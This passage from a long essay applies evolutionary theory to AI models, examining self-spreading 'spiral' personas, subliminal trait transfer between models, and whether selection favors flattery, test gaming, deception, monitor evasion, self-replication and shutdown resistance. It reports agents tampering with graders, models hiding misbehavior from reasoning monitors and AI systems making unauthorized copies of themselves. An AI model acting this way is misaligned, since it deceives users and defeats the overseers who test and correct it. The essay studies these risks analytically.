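There is a good case that a prompt is only part of the environment in which weights compete. A moth's success depends on the color of the bark it rests on, but the bark is not a replicator. A system prompt likewise affects which model does best, and it often just describes a particular workplace. If a bank's prompt gives the wrong opening hours, the staff correct it by checking the actual hours, so the next prompt doesn't inherit the mistake.

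But part of one replicator's environment can also be a replicator itself. Dawkins made this point about genes, each of which has to succeed in bodies that other genes help to build. Bark, unlike a gene, isn't a replicator, because new bark doesn't get its soot by copying old bark. Whether a prompt is a replicator therefore depends on whether its later versions get their content from earlier ones or from the situation they describe.

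An experiment could settle whether a given text is a replicator. Researchers would make two versions of a skill that differ in one instruction, assign them at random to similar projects using the same weights, and track the copies that developers make. If later copies keep the difference, the skill is a replicator. If one version also leaves more copies because agents work better with it, the skill is a replicator under selection. If developers soon rewrite both versions to match their own projects, the instruction is not a replicator.

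The evolved prompts and scaffolds pass both parts of this test, but only because researchers built the copying rule into their systems. Public skills clearly pass the first part, since half of the files are exact copies. Whether they pass the second is still unclear because the largest registry ranks skills by number of installs, according to *@skills*, so a skill may gain copies mainly because it already has many.

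## Can a persona spread from model to model without any weight file?

A persona can spread without a weight file because a few hundred words can produce much the same character in a new conversation, and anyone can paste those words into another company's model. A persona has no file of its own, though copying the weights of a model that displays it also copies the persona. In 2025 some ChatGPT users began to spread personas by sharing text this way, and many of them seem to have believed that the personas were conscious.

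### How text can carry a character

Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph telling a chatbot that it is an awakened being called Lumen, who talks about spirals and a fear of being forgotten. The model replies in character because it produces text that fits its context. After a few weeks, the user is fond of Lumen and asks how to keep it. The model writes a paragraph describing Lumen, the user posts it on a forum, and a stranger pastes it into Gemini or Claude. If that model also replies as Lumen, the persona has spread to different weights without anyone copying a weight file.

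A persona can also spread through training, though more slowly. Developers train new models on text from the web, which includes many posted conversations with older models. Some later models from other companies have told users that they were ChatGPT, apparently because so much of their training text shows an assistant introducing itself by that name. A developer who deliberately trains a model on ChatGPT's answers can get the same result. This route takes months and needs a training run, which changes the new model's weights, but those weights don't have to descend from ChatGPT's.

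### The spiral personas of 2025

The fullest description of personas passing through text is *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which Adele Lopez (2025) published on the forum LessWrong. She looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and used no AI to find or record cases because a model might distort the results. She named the characters Spiral Personas because so many wrote about "The Spiral", a vague symbol of self-awareness, recursion and unity among AIs.

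Typically, a ChatGPT user reported in April 2025 that an AI had "awakened", then introduced the persona on Reddit in May with a long statement the persona had written. By June the user and persona often had a project together, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a set of prompts for calling up more personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, which retells these events, adds that users replied to one another with pasted AI text, so two AIs were in effect talking. One user wrote, "We are being used as copy and paste bots."

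In Lopez's terms, a seed is a short prompt that brings out a persona of this general type, and a spore describes one particular persona in enough detail to restore it in a new conversation. Most people made spores for their own use, but some spread them widely. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that they produced the right sort of character about half the time.

Almost all the cases began with ChatGPT, and probably with GPT-4o. Users then moved many of the personas to other models, and Lopez says the persona often suggested the move. Most large models could keep a persona going, but GPT-4o was almost the only one that produced such personas without a seed. In a comment on Lopez's post, someone who had been through an episode of this kind described condensing a persona into a short "personality sigil". Pasting the sigil into GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude or Kimi brought back the same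 persona. Models that reason at length before answering soon drifted out of character.

All this is weak evidence that anything passed between models. Lopez found people because they posted a lot, so she would have missed anyone who tried a seed and lost interest. She had few transcripts showing how cases began. She names drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of other heavy ChatGPT users. The frequency of the projects is also uncertain, since Lopez calls them "a very consistent development" while CivAI puts them at about 30 percent of cases. The person who moved a persona between models was the only judge of whether it was the same one, and had spent months in what the comment describes as a trance-like state. A blind test, in which strangers matched each model's replies to one of several sigils, would be much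 more convincing.

In a small check, Lopez gave several models a message that a persona had written in emoji and other symbols, and asked what it meant. Most answers mentioned cycles, awareness and a mind that nobody should confine, but Kimi interpreted the message as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think. Lopez concluded that the symbols carried some meaning, though the fidelity was "rather poor".

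### Copied, or rebuilt each time?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more general objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He was criticizing memetics, which treats ideas and habits as replicators. Its name comes from "meme", Dawkins's word for a cultural counterpart of the gene. Sperber argued that a chain of causes can link a series of very similar items even though none inherited its form from the one before.

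On Sperber's definition, B is a copy of A if A caused B, B resembles A in the relevant respects, and the process that made B got the information behind that resemblance from A. *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), a blog post by a defender of memetics, describes Sperber's test case. People who try to reproduce a random scribble from memory do badly, but they do well with a five-pointed star because they recognize it and then draw one from what they already know. The new star therefore fails the third condition, even if it closely resembles the old one.

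Spiral personas may be like the star. If models trained on similar text adopt the same mystical character after a slight cue, the seed triggers the character but supplies little of its content. Another commenter on Lopez's post compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. The other proteins could already take that shape, so a prion passes on hardly any information. The comparison still allows for inheritance, because the same protein can misfold in several ways, called strains, and each strain tends to produce more of its own kind.

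Several observations suggest that the persona came mostly from the models rather than from text passed between users. The main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts. John David Pressman, who also commented on Lopez's post, had written in March 2024 about themes that kept turning up in the output of models trained only to predict text, including recursion, the void, weaving and life inside a dream. Cases also multiplied suddenly at the start of April 2025, just after a March 27 update to GPT-4o that Lopez considers the most likely cause. A text passing from user to user would more likely have spread gradually.

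Cases also became less common in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to a comment on *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay from 2026, the model's final retirement seems to have ended new cases on any large scale. The seeds were still online, and other models could still respond to them. This pattern is what one would expect if the character came mainly from GPT-4o's weights, but a copied text might also stop spreading after losing its best host, and the comment is only one reader's impression.

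Defenders of memes reply to the star example that people can draw a star from knowledge only because they once learned it from somebody else's star, so the copying happened earlier. Similarly, a model must have learned its mystical character from something in its training text, such as science fiction, spiritual writing or old AI transcripts. This is right, but it makes the training text the persona's parent, so the seed isn't an ancestor. Two models that learned the character from the same text would be siblings, even if a user had carried a seed from one to the other.

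Copying and rebuilding can also occur together. *Is cultural evolution different because it is constructive?* (2014) quotes an example from Sperber and Nicolas Claidière in which a student taking notes corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake. Her notes preserve the lecturer's sentence, but she gets the spelling from her own knowledge. A persona's name could likewise come from a spore while its talk of spirals comes from the model. The difference matters because selection can accumulate changes only in features that later copies keep. Researchers on human culture disagree over whether transmission preserves variants for selection to act on or people recreate them each time (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*).

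### What survives fifty retellings

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of model instances to see what lasted. The first instance reworked a human-written text and passed the result to a fresh instance, and so on for 50 steps. The experiment used six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks (rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it or continuing it). Each combination was run five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. At each step, programs scored the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

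For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

The slope *s* measures how much of the difference between two starting texts remains at the end. If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves every text toward the same value, *I* / (1 − *s*). They call this value an attractor and use 1 − *s* to measure its strength.

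Suppose two texts have positivity scores of 0.8 and −0.4, and the attractor is at 0.5. If the slope is 0.9, the texts end at 0.77 and −0.31, so most of the original difference remains. If the slope is 0.1, they end at 0.53 and 0.41, and a reader could hardly tell which one started out more positive. A slope near 1 indicates that the models are copying the text, while a slope near 0 indicates that they have rewritten it to fit their own tendencies.

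Every combination had an attractor. The pull was weakest when models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. The direction of the pull also differed between models, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini tending to lengthen them. A persona that writes a new description of itself has about as much freedom as a model taking inspiration from a text, so its original features would probably fade over many rewrites. Moving it to another model might also pull it toward a different character.

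However, these models are old, and the four scores would miss a detail such as a name. People also spread many seeds by pasting them, which copies every character exactly. A seed can therefore be an excellent replicator even if the persona it produces comes mostly from the model and differs from one model to another.

Researchers could test whether the persona is copied too by writing two seeds that differ only in arbitrary details. The persona in one seed might sign with a triangle and call its user "keeper", while the persona in the other signs with a square and says "pilot". A fresh instance would receive one of the seeds, hold a standard conversation and write a new seed for the next instance. Control chains would start from a general request for an awakened AI, to show how often triangles and "keeper" appear without either seed. Spirals would not work as a marker, because models tend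 to produce them from either seed.

If each transfer keeps the triangle 90 percent of the time, about 59 percent of chains will still have it after five transfers and 35 percent after ten. If each transfer keeps it half the time, 3 percent of chains will still have it after five, not counting any that reintroduce it by chance. Once both sets of chains look like the controls, the original difference is gone. Switching to a different model halfway would show whether the details survive a change of weights.

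The instructions also need testing, because a model told to preserve a persona exactly may do so only because it was told to. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) took a similar precaution when it reran a telephone game with ordinary messages over 15 transmissions. In one version, it removed every instruction about accuracy and told the models only to relay the message. Neither Lopez nor *Persona Parasitology* reports a controlled test on seeds.

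### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose cats more often than before.

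Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights slightly, and when the starting weights match, the changes that make those numbers more likely also tend to make the teacher's preference more likely. In an unrelated model, training on the same numbers would change weights that do other things. A Lumen seed doesn't require shared starting weights, because any model that can interpret its words can respond to it.

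In another respect, subliminal learning is a clearer case of copying than the spiral personas. A teacher that loves cats and one that loves eagles produce lists that look equally meaningless, yet students trained on them can end up with different preferences. The information that makes a student resemble its teacher must have come from the teacher, as Sperber's third condition requires. But the experiment covers only one step from teacher to student, so it doesn't show that a preference would last for several generations. Some preferences, including one for dolphins, didn't transfer at all.

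Changes to the training or test setup can also weaken or remove the effect. Nief and colleagues trained their students with adapters, leaving the base model unchanged. With wolves as the favorite animal and the best adapter size for that test, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9 percent of answers. Larger and smaller adapters worked less well, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

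Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent when they trained all the weights. But explicit penalties that limited how the model could adapt brought the effect back, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. Training on more data made it stronger.

A related effect can cross between model families. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a biased teacher answered open-ended questions instead of writing lists of numbers. The bias passed between families such as Gemma and GPT even after filters had removed every explicit mention of it. Jürß and Liò looked for the remaining traces by averaging the meaning of all the answers in a dataset and subtracting the average for an unbiased model. When GPT-4.1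 had a bias toward the United Kingdom, the words closest to the result included "telly", "bloke" and "chap".

They used this method to guess the topic of each bias. When they could compare the biased answers with clean answers from the same model, the 20 closest terms included a related one for 97 percent of the datasets. When they didn't know which model had written the answers, the share fell to 57 percent. Lopez recommends that developers leave all spiral material out of training data. The phantom-transfer result suggests that deleting the obvious words might not be enough, since a persona's other habits of speech could remain.

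### Does the persona try to spread?

Lopez considers two explanations for why the personas promote themselves. Models may have happened to produce a kind of text that makes people repost it, so that this kind became common while others disappeared. Or the personas may have acted deliberately, as agents with an interest in producing more of their kind. She finds deliberate action plausible in many cases. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a code that most people can't read without a computer. But she thinks it most likely that the spread was mainly unplanned.

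*Persona Parasitology* distinguishes a persona's aims from how well the text behind it spreads. It treats the replicator as a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and the persona as only a symptom, like a cough. A persona could be sincerely kind to its user even if the text behind it spreads aggressively and does harm. Expressions of suffering might become common simply because they move people to post, so they would be poor evidence of what the persona wants or feels.

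This view also predicts that the harm a persona does to its user depends on how it spreads. A persona that relies on a long private relationship does better if its user stays well enough to keep talking. One that spreads through posts can do more damage and still spread, because its user only has to function long enough to publish them. According to the essay, distinct types were likely to develop within about a year, each suited to its own route, and if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection.

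Another commenter on Lopez's post, who writes as nostalgebraist, thinks these accounts leave out the users' reasons. Someone who believes a conscious being is in trouble will naturally post on its behalf. Describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches would miss that Christians think it is true. Morin (2016) makes a similar point in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, arguing that culture spreads largely through argument and selective trust rather than imitation. Lopez accepts that many users acted from altruism or curiosity, but doesn't think this makes the relationship less parasitic when it harms them.

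These accounts disagree about what the interactor is:

| Account | What gets copied | Interactor |
|---|---|---|
| The persona pursues its own spread | The seed or spore | The persona's conversation with its user |
| Selection leaves the texts that spread | The seed or spore | The same conversation |
| Users spread what they believe | The belief, with the text as evidence for it | The user who persuades others |
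| The model rebuilds the character from a cue | The weights | The fleet |

The persona's aims don't change the roles in the first two rows. In both, the outcome of a conversation determines whether the user posts the seed, so the seed is the replicator and the conversation is the interactor. When the model rebuilds the character, the persona is instead a trait of the weights, but it can still affect how many copies of the weights exist. Many people with spiral personas grieved when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and protests by its users soon brought the model back.

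Whether a persona pursues its spread affects how quickly it can adapt. Lopez counts 128 days between April 1 and August 7, 2025, which is time for about 18 transfers if a seed took a week to pass from one user to the next. A seed that left 50 percent more copies than its rivals at each transfer could have grown from one in a thousand to about 60 percent of all seeds. That is enough time for selection to make the better existing seeds common, but very little for it to build an elaborate strategy by trial and error. Some users and personas were also designing and testing seeds, which could produce effective seeds much faster.

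To test whether a persona is deliberately trying to spread, researchers could tell it that a forum now deletes any post with symbols in it and then, without mentioning the symbols again, ask it for an introduction to post there. A persona that was trying to spread should leave the symbols out at once. If it had only learned a style that used to spread, it would probably keep using them, and posts without symbols would become common only after moderators had deleted the rest. But a capable model might drop the symbols just to be helpful, so the researchers would also need to give the same instructions to an ordinary assistant with no persona to preserve.

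## Which traits does selection on weights favor when instances never reproduce?

A trait spreads if it leads people to copy the weights behind it more than they copy rival weights. Its effect on an instance matters only if it affects that copying. Suppose one coding agent stops as soon as the tests pass, while another spends an extra half hour rechecking finished work. The second agent's instances last longer, but each task costs more. If customers move to the cheaper agent, selection favors the weights whose instances end sooner.

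A honeybee worker usually dies after stinging a bear, but selection still favors stinging when it saves a colony that will raise new queens. Hamilton's rule compares this benefit with the offspring a helper gives up. A model instance never reproduces, so it has none to give up. If it ends early, the only loss to its weights is the value of the unfinished work.

Restarting a one-line question costs almost nothing, but if an agent crashes on the third day of a job, the customer pays for three days of computing again. Selection can therefore favor instances that save their progress and recover from crashes. Customers would probably drop an agent that resisted a person trying to stop the job, so selection is unlikely to favor that trait.

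### What makes people copy weights

The most obvious trait that selection favors is usefulness, as when a company sends more work to the model that repairs more bugs per dollar. A model can also keep users without doing better work, for example by ending every answer with a question that invites another message.

Flattery may work in the same way. Boudry thinks companies, regulators and consumers together push models so far toward obedience and helpfulness that the models become overcautious and sycophantic. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which trial users liked and OpenAI withdrew within days. It shows that flattery can appeal to users in a short trial, but not whether it keeps them as customers for a year.

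Flattery can raise user retention at first and lower it later. Suppose a plain model keeps 90 percent of its users each month. A flattering version keeps 95 percent a month for three months, then only 85 percent as people find that its praise means little. After three months, the flattering version still has 86 percent of its users and the plain one has 73 percent. After a year, the flattering version has 20 percent and the plain one has 28 percent. A developer who stopped the trial at three months would release the version that keeps fewer users over the year. If the flattering version instead kept 92 percent every month, it would end the year with 30 percent more users than the plain one. To find out which pattern holds, a developer would have to assign users to the two versions at random and follow them for many months.

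Passing tests matters most before release. A model can pass because it does the work well or because it has found a weakness in the test. Lo and Zhao note that in the 2026 OpenAI capability evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, much of what the agents did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. If nobody had noticed and the scores had decided a release, this behavior would have led to more copies of the weights that produced it.

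### How much risk of rejection a trait can bear

Suppose a trait increases a released model's copies by 10 percent but also gives its developer a reason to reject the checkpoint before release. Let *q* be the chance of rejection, and suppose that a rejected checkpoint gets no copies at all. For every copy that a rival without the trait would have, the checkpoint can expect

(1 − *q*) × 1.10

copies. This is more than 1 only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. At a 5 percent risk the checkpoint can expect 1.045 copies, and selection favors the trait. At a 15 percent risk it can expect 0.935, and selection works against the trait even though users like it as much as before.

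For a trait that increases copying by a fraction *g*, the limit on its risk is *g* / (1 + *g*). That limit is about 1 percent for a trait that increases copying by 1 percent, and 50 percent for one that doubles it. A developer's tests therefore work best against faults with a small commercial payoff.

A new test can change whether selection favors flattery even when users' tastes stay the same. If a developer has no test for flattery, *q* may be close to zero, and a 10 percent gain is enough for selection to favor the trait. If a new test catches flattering checkpoints three times in ten, that gain is too small. However, a checkpoint that flattered customers but not testers would keep the gain and avoid most of the risk of rejection. Selection would then favor checkpoints that could tell a test from ordinary use, provided that some candidates could already do so and the difference carried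 over to later models.

### Selfish or domesticated?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would make advanced AIs selfish. Boudry and Friederich summarize his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before disputing it. He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that selection in nature usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves mainly when it helps relatives or when others return the favor, and Hendrycks thinks neither exception is likely to protect people from AIs that surpass them in every kind of thinking. AIs also copy themselves much faster than animals breed, so they could become selfish quickly.

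A replicator can be "selfish" in Dawkins's sense even when the interactor that carries it is not. For example, a gene that makes a bee die for her colony is selfish because the behavior spreads the gene, but the bee is not selfish. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about domesticated animals and AI. It is especially clear for instances that never reproduce, because selection on weights can favor instances that stop on request and help other instances of the same checkpoint. Such instances could still harm people if the harm increased the number of copies.

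Boudry and Friederich mainly compare selection on AI systems to domestication. People decide which systems to copy, and they can choose docile and obedient ones, as breeders did with dogs. Engineers also partly understand what their changes will do, make large leaps instead of small random ones, and borrow ideas from competitors. For these reasons, Boudry and Friederich consider AI development a marginal case of natural selection, even in a ruthless market. But they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AIs were to "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

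Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticize this answer in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment that no breeder controls, and they doubt that breeders can stay in control. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping, but developers select AI for cognitive ability. The three expect that selection to make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

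Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability need not bring a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, and better moves give it no influence over who copies it. An agent that writes code and reports on its own work has that influence, whether or not it has a drive to dominate.

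The critics also point out that selection continues after a developer has chosen a docile model. In a passage Boudry quotes, they say that downstream platforms may select for engagement, virality or evasion of filters, and that adversaries may select for offensive capability. Boudry accepts this but denies that the selection is blind. People with different tastes bred dogs in many directions, and he expects a variety of AI breeders to make convergence on one dangerous type less likely. He compares breeding an addictive chatbot to a tobacco company designing an addictive cigarette, where the harm comes from human intentions.

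The two sides agree more than they seem to about which traits spread. Both expect people to copy some models for traits that harm other people or the users themselves. They disagree about whether it helps to call such a model selfish. The rule for traits predicts that an engaging model will gain copies when platforms want engagement, whether or not we call the model selfish.

### When control selects for evasion

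The critics' most general warning is that imperfect human control over AI reproduction selects most strongly for traits that let AI systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They want that control to be centralized and complete.

Lo and Zhao put numbers on a version of this problem. In their coevolution model, aligned behavior means providing a service to people at a cost to the AI's own replication, and self-directed behavior means spending everything on replication. People penalize AI that they judge to be self-directed by cutting its copies. In one example, aligned behavior costs 10 percent of the copies, and people misjudge one case in ten. A display type only looks aligned, which costs it 15 percent, and an escape type replicates where people can't penalize it, which costs 20 percent. Copies relative to an unpenalized self-directed type are then:

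| Penalty | Self-directed | Genuinely aligned | Display | Escape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Genuinely aligned |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Genuine alignment wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A weaker penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of being aligned. A stronger one falls too heavily on aligned systems that people misjudge, while the display type avoids it. Lo and Zhao cite a related 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that when training penalized misbehavior visible in a model's written reasoning, the model learned to hide the misbehavior and kept doing it.

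More accurate judgment helps more than harsher punishment. By the same formulas, if people misjudged only one case in twenty, selection would favor genuine alignment at every penalty above about 11 percent. So control doesn't have to be as complete as the three critics demand, but it has to be accurate enough that pretending leaves a model worse off than complying.

### The exchange of July 2026

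Boudry summarized his case in a PNAS letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. His three critics, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), answered on July 2 in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong because people will judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior. Such testing can miss rare, catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails disastrously in one run out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure. A fleet with 10 million daily runs would fail about 100 times a day.

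Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this isn't yet a result of evolution, but that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm.

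Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders judged dogs by outward behavior for millennia without knowing genetics. This is true, but a dog doesn't behave better because it recognizes a breeding trial. Boudry also thinks the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology, citing opposition to nuclear energy. Still, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on at least one policy.

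His most relevant argument is that a deployed language model has no stake in deception, because "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". A moth with misleading wing markings does have a stake, because its genes leave more copies if the markings fool birds.

This is right about an instance but can be wrong about its weights. Suppose a coding agent claims to have tested a repair when it hasn't. If customers rarely check, they may see a fast, reliable agent and buy more of its work, and the provider then loads more copies of the weights. The false reports can increase copying even if nobody intends them to. Boudry's better argument is that laboratories retrain models when they find deception, so deception seems to reduce fitness. That depends on how often they find it. By the earlier formula, if false reports add 10 percent to sales, they increase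 copying overall when the developer catches and rejects fewer than 9 percent of the checkpoints that make them.

### Selection without a struggle to survive

Boudry draws on Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler notes that every living thing got its DNA through an unbroken chain of physical copying. An organism that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on, so self-preservation is a precondition for every other trait. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures according to how well they perform on the tasks people care about, not on whole systems that have to survive.

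An instance can end without breaking the chain of copying, because the weights stay in storage. The training procedures can also outlast any released checkpoint. Selection therefore does not generally favor self-preservation in instances.

But the conclusion is narrower than the title of Drexler's essay. Selecting parameters for performance can still favor flattery or gaming tests if people mistake these for performance. His claim is also about development, while customers and providers keep choosing among whole deployed systems. For example, a provider that retires a model for doing harm is reacting to the combined effect of the weights, the prompt and the tools.

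Self-preservation could also arise without selection for it, if the argument from instrumental convergence is sound. That argument, which Boudry considers weak, is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. If a model resisted shutdown for this reason, selection on its weights would usually work against the trait, as long as people noticed it and copied a different model.

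### When people restore what helped them

These arguments leave open whether selection will keep favoring helpful behavior. Lo and Zhao's coevolution model gives one reason it might. A single failure can hit every instance of a lineage at once. If people then restore the AIs that helped them first, helpful lineages are more likely to survive such failures.

Such insurance can be worthwhile because growth compounds. Suppose a lineage grows by 10 percent a month, but in a bad month a shared failure leaves it with a tenth of its copies. Twenty-four good months multiply the copies by about 9.8, and one bad month erases that gain. The lineage shrinks in the long run if failures come more often than about once in 25 months. If the failures struck different copies at different times, the lineage could lose up to 10 percent of its copies each month without shrinking.

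In the model, each cycle of training and deployment lasts from a few months to a year. In a normal cycle, an aligned instance gives up a fraction *c* of its yield, which is the number of new instances that its resources would pay for. With probability *p*, a cycle brings a shared failure instead. People then restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage can also restore some instances without help, and *a* is this capacity as a fraction of what human restoration provides. If people offer restoration but no other rewards, the share of aligned behavior that grows fastest is

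*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the protection that an instance can get without being aligned, either because people make mistakes or because the lineage restores itself.

Take *p* = 0.02, which is one failure in 50 cycles, and *c* = 0.10. The formula gives these shares:

| People restore the right instances | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity |
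|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 10% |
| 95% of the time | 15% | 4% |
| 90% of the time | 8% | 0 |
| 85% of the time | 0 | 0 |

Even when AI depends completely on people and their judgment is perfect, selection favors aligned behavior only a fifth of the time. It never does if people's accuracy falls to about 85.5 percent, or if self-restoration reaches about 20 percent of human capacity, however accurate people are. Selection therefore favors aligned behavior only if AI depends enough on people and people reserve enough of their help for AI that helps them.

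Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. If people, with the same accuracy, give a bonus worth a fraction *B* of the normal yield, full alignment wins when (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. At 95 percent accuracy, a bonus of about 11 percent is enough in this example. Lo and Zhao point out that the condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness.

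The conditions that favor aligned behavior can also disappear. Once a lineage can protect itself better by using the same resources to restore itself, it does better to do so, and aligned behavior drops abruptly to zero. If the AI population grows while the amount of human help stays fixed, each AI may receive too little. Judging AI also takes effort, so people may leave it to others if they get the same benefits anyway.

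Selection may also favor some alignment, but too little to keep the human population from declining. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. Assuming no bonus and no self-restoration, selection favored enough alignment in 2.4 percent of them. With a bonus of 20 percent of the normal yield, it did so in 36.4 percent. These percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody has measured most of the quantities, including how often failures affect a whole lineage.

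### The assumption that instances have offspring

Lo and Zhao treat an instance as an individual with offspring, by which they mean the instances that continue into the next cycle. Ordinary instances don't have offspring, but the assumption is partly harmless because the growth equation uses only a lineage's average results. The equation would stay the same if instances couldn't reproduce and the provider loaded new copies in proportion to the lineage's results.

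The assumption matters more when people decide whom to help. In the model, they can restore a helpful instance and leave an unhelpful one of the same lineage switched off, but after a real outage, engineers normally reload the checkpoint for everybody. The reward goes to the weights, so a lineage benefits only if its overall record affects how many copies the engineers load. Self-directed instances are also hard to find in today's services, because the company decides whether to spend revenue on more servers.

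The model also assumes that instances of one lineage choose their actions independently, so a lineage can be helpful in some places and self-directed in others. But instances with the same weights may well act alike in similar situations. Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case in which all instances do the same thing in each cycle. Selection then favors either full alignment or none, except in exact ties. With the numbers used above, full alignment wins only if people's accuracy is at least 99.4 percent, even when the lineage can't restore itself at all. With perfect accuracy, full alignment wins only if self-restoration stays below about 0.6 percent of human capacity. Real fleets probably fall between these cases, since their instances share weights but work in different contexts.

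### If instances stopped being sterile

An agent that copied its weights to an outside computer and started them there would have reproduced. For such copies to spread, each would have to make more than one new copy, on average, before somebody deleted it. If defenders deleted a quarter of the escaped copies every week, a copy would last four weeks on average and would need to make more than one new copy in that time.

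Surviving longer would then let an agent leave more copies, which is not true of ordinary instances. An agent that stayed hidden for eight weeks would leave twice as many copies as one that lasted four, if both copied themselves at the same rate. But exact copies would not evolve. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread at different rates but have no source of mutations. To evolve, escaped agents would also need to pass on differences, for instance by training their copies further. Selection could then favor the traits that Hendrycks expects.

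| Trait | Sterile instances | Instances that copy their own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to customers | Favored | Favored only where it brings computing power or protection |
| Flattery | Favored while the risk of rejection is low | Favored toward people who could host or delete copies |
| Passing developers' tests | Favored, even if the model only pretends | Of little value outside developers' control |
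| Finishing a long job | Favored when a restart is expensive | Favored only if the job helps copying |
| Resisting shutdown | Usually costs copies | Favored |
| Helping instances with the same weights | Favored if it improves the fleet's record | Favored until copies differ and compete |

The prediction that selection will favor self-preserving AIs therefore depends on instances reproducing, but the predictions about flattery and deception do not. Boudry's distinction between domesticated and feral AI is useful for assessing the prediction about self-preservation but much less useful for assessing the others.

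### Observations that would separate the views

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model could evolve, not only whether the model is capable or deceptive. One such measure would be the average number of further copies each escaped copy makes. A value that stayed well below 1 would support Boudry's view that ferality is still remote, while a value above 1 combined with inherited differences would mean the ecosystem scenario had begun.

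Scores on alignment tests would improve whether models were becoming more aligned or only better at appearing aligned. The improving scores therefore can't establish Will Rinehart's claim, cited by Boudry, that competition is making models more aligned. Researchers could compare released checkpoints with rejected ones from the same training effort, using tests that played no part in the choice. If domestication works, the released checkpoints should do better on those tests too. If they do better only on the tests that developers used, selection is favoring the appearance of alignment.

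Researchers could use open models to test what happens when many people select which weights get copied. They could take several unrelated base models and measure whether the most-copied derivatives change in the same direction, for example by refusing fewer dangerous requests. If Boudry's comparison with dogs holds, the derivatives should change in different directions. If Müller and colleagues are right, harmful traits should return wherever platforms or adversaries reward them, even if the original developers had selected against them.

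Records of outages that affect several AI models at once would be useful for testing the coevolution model. They would show whether providers restore capacity sooner to the models that had served people best or to those that bring in the most money.

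## Does evolution by selection need replicators at all?

When a developer trains a successor from scratch, the new model inherits no weights from the old one but may still resemble it. Such resemblance can be enough for evolution by selection, according to a tradition in biology older than Dawkins's concept of replicators.

### Lewontin's three conditions

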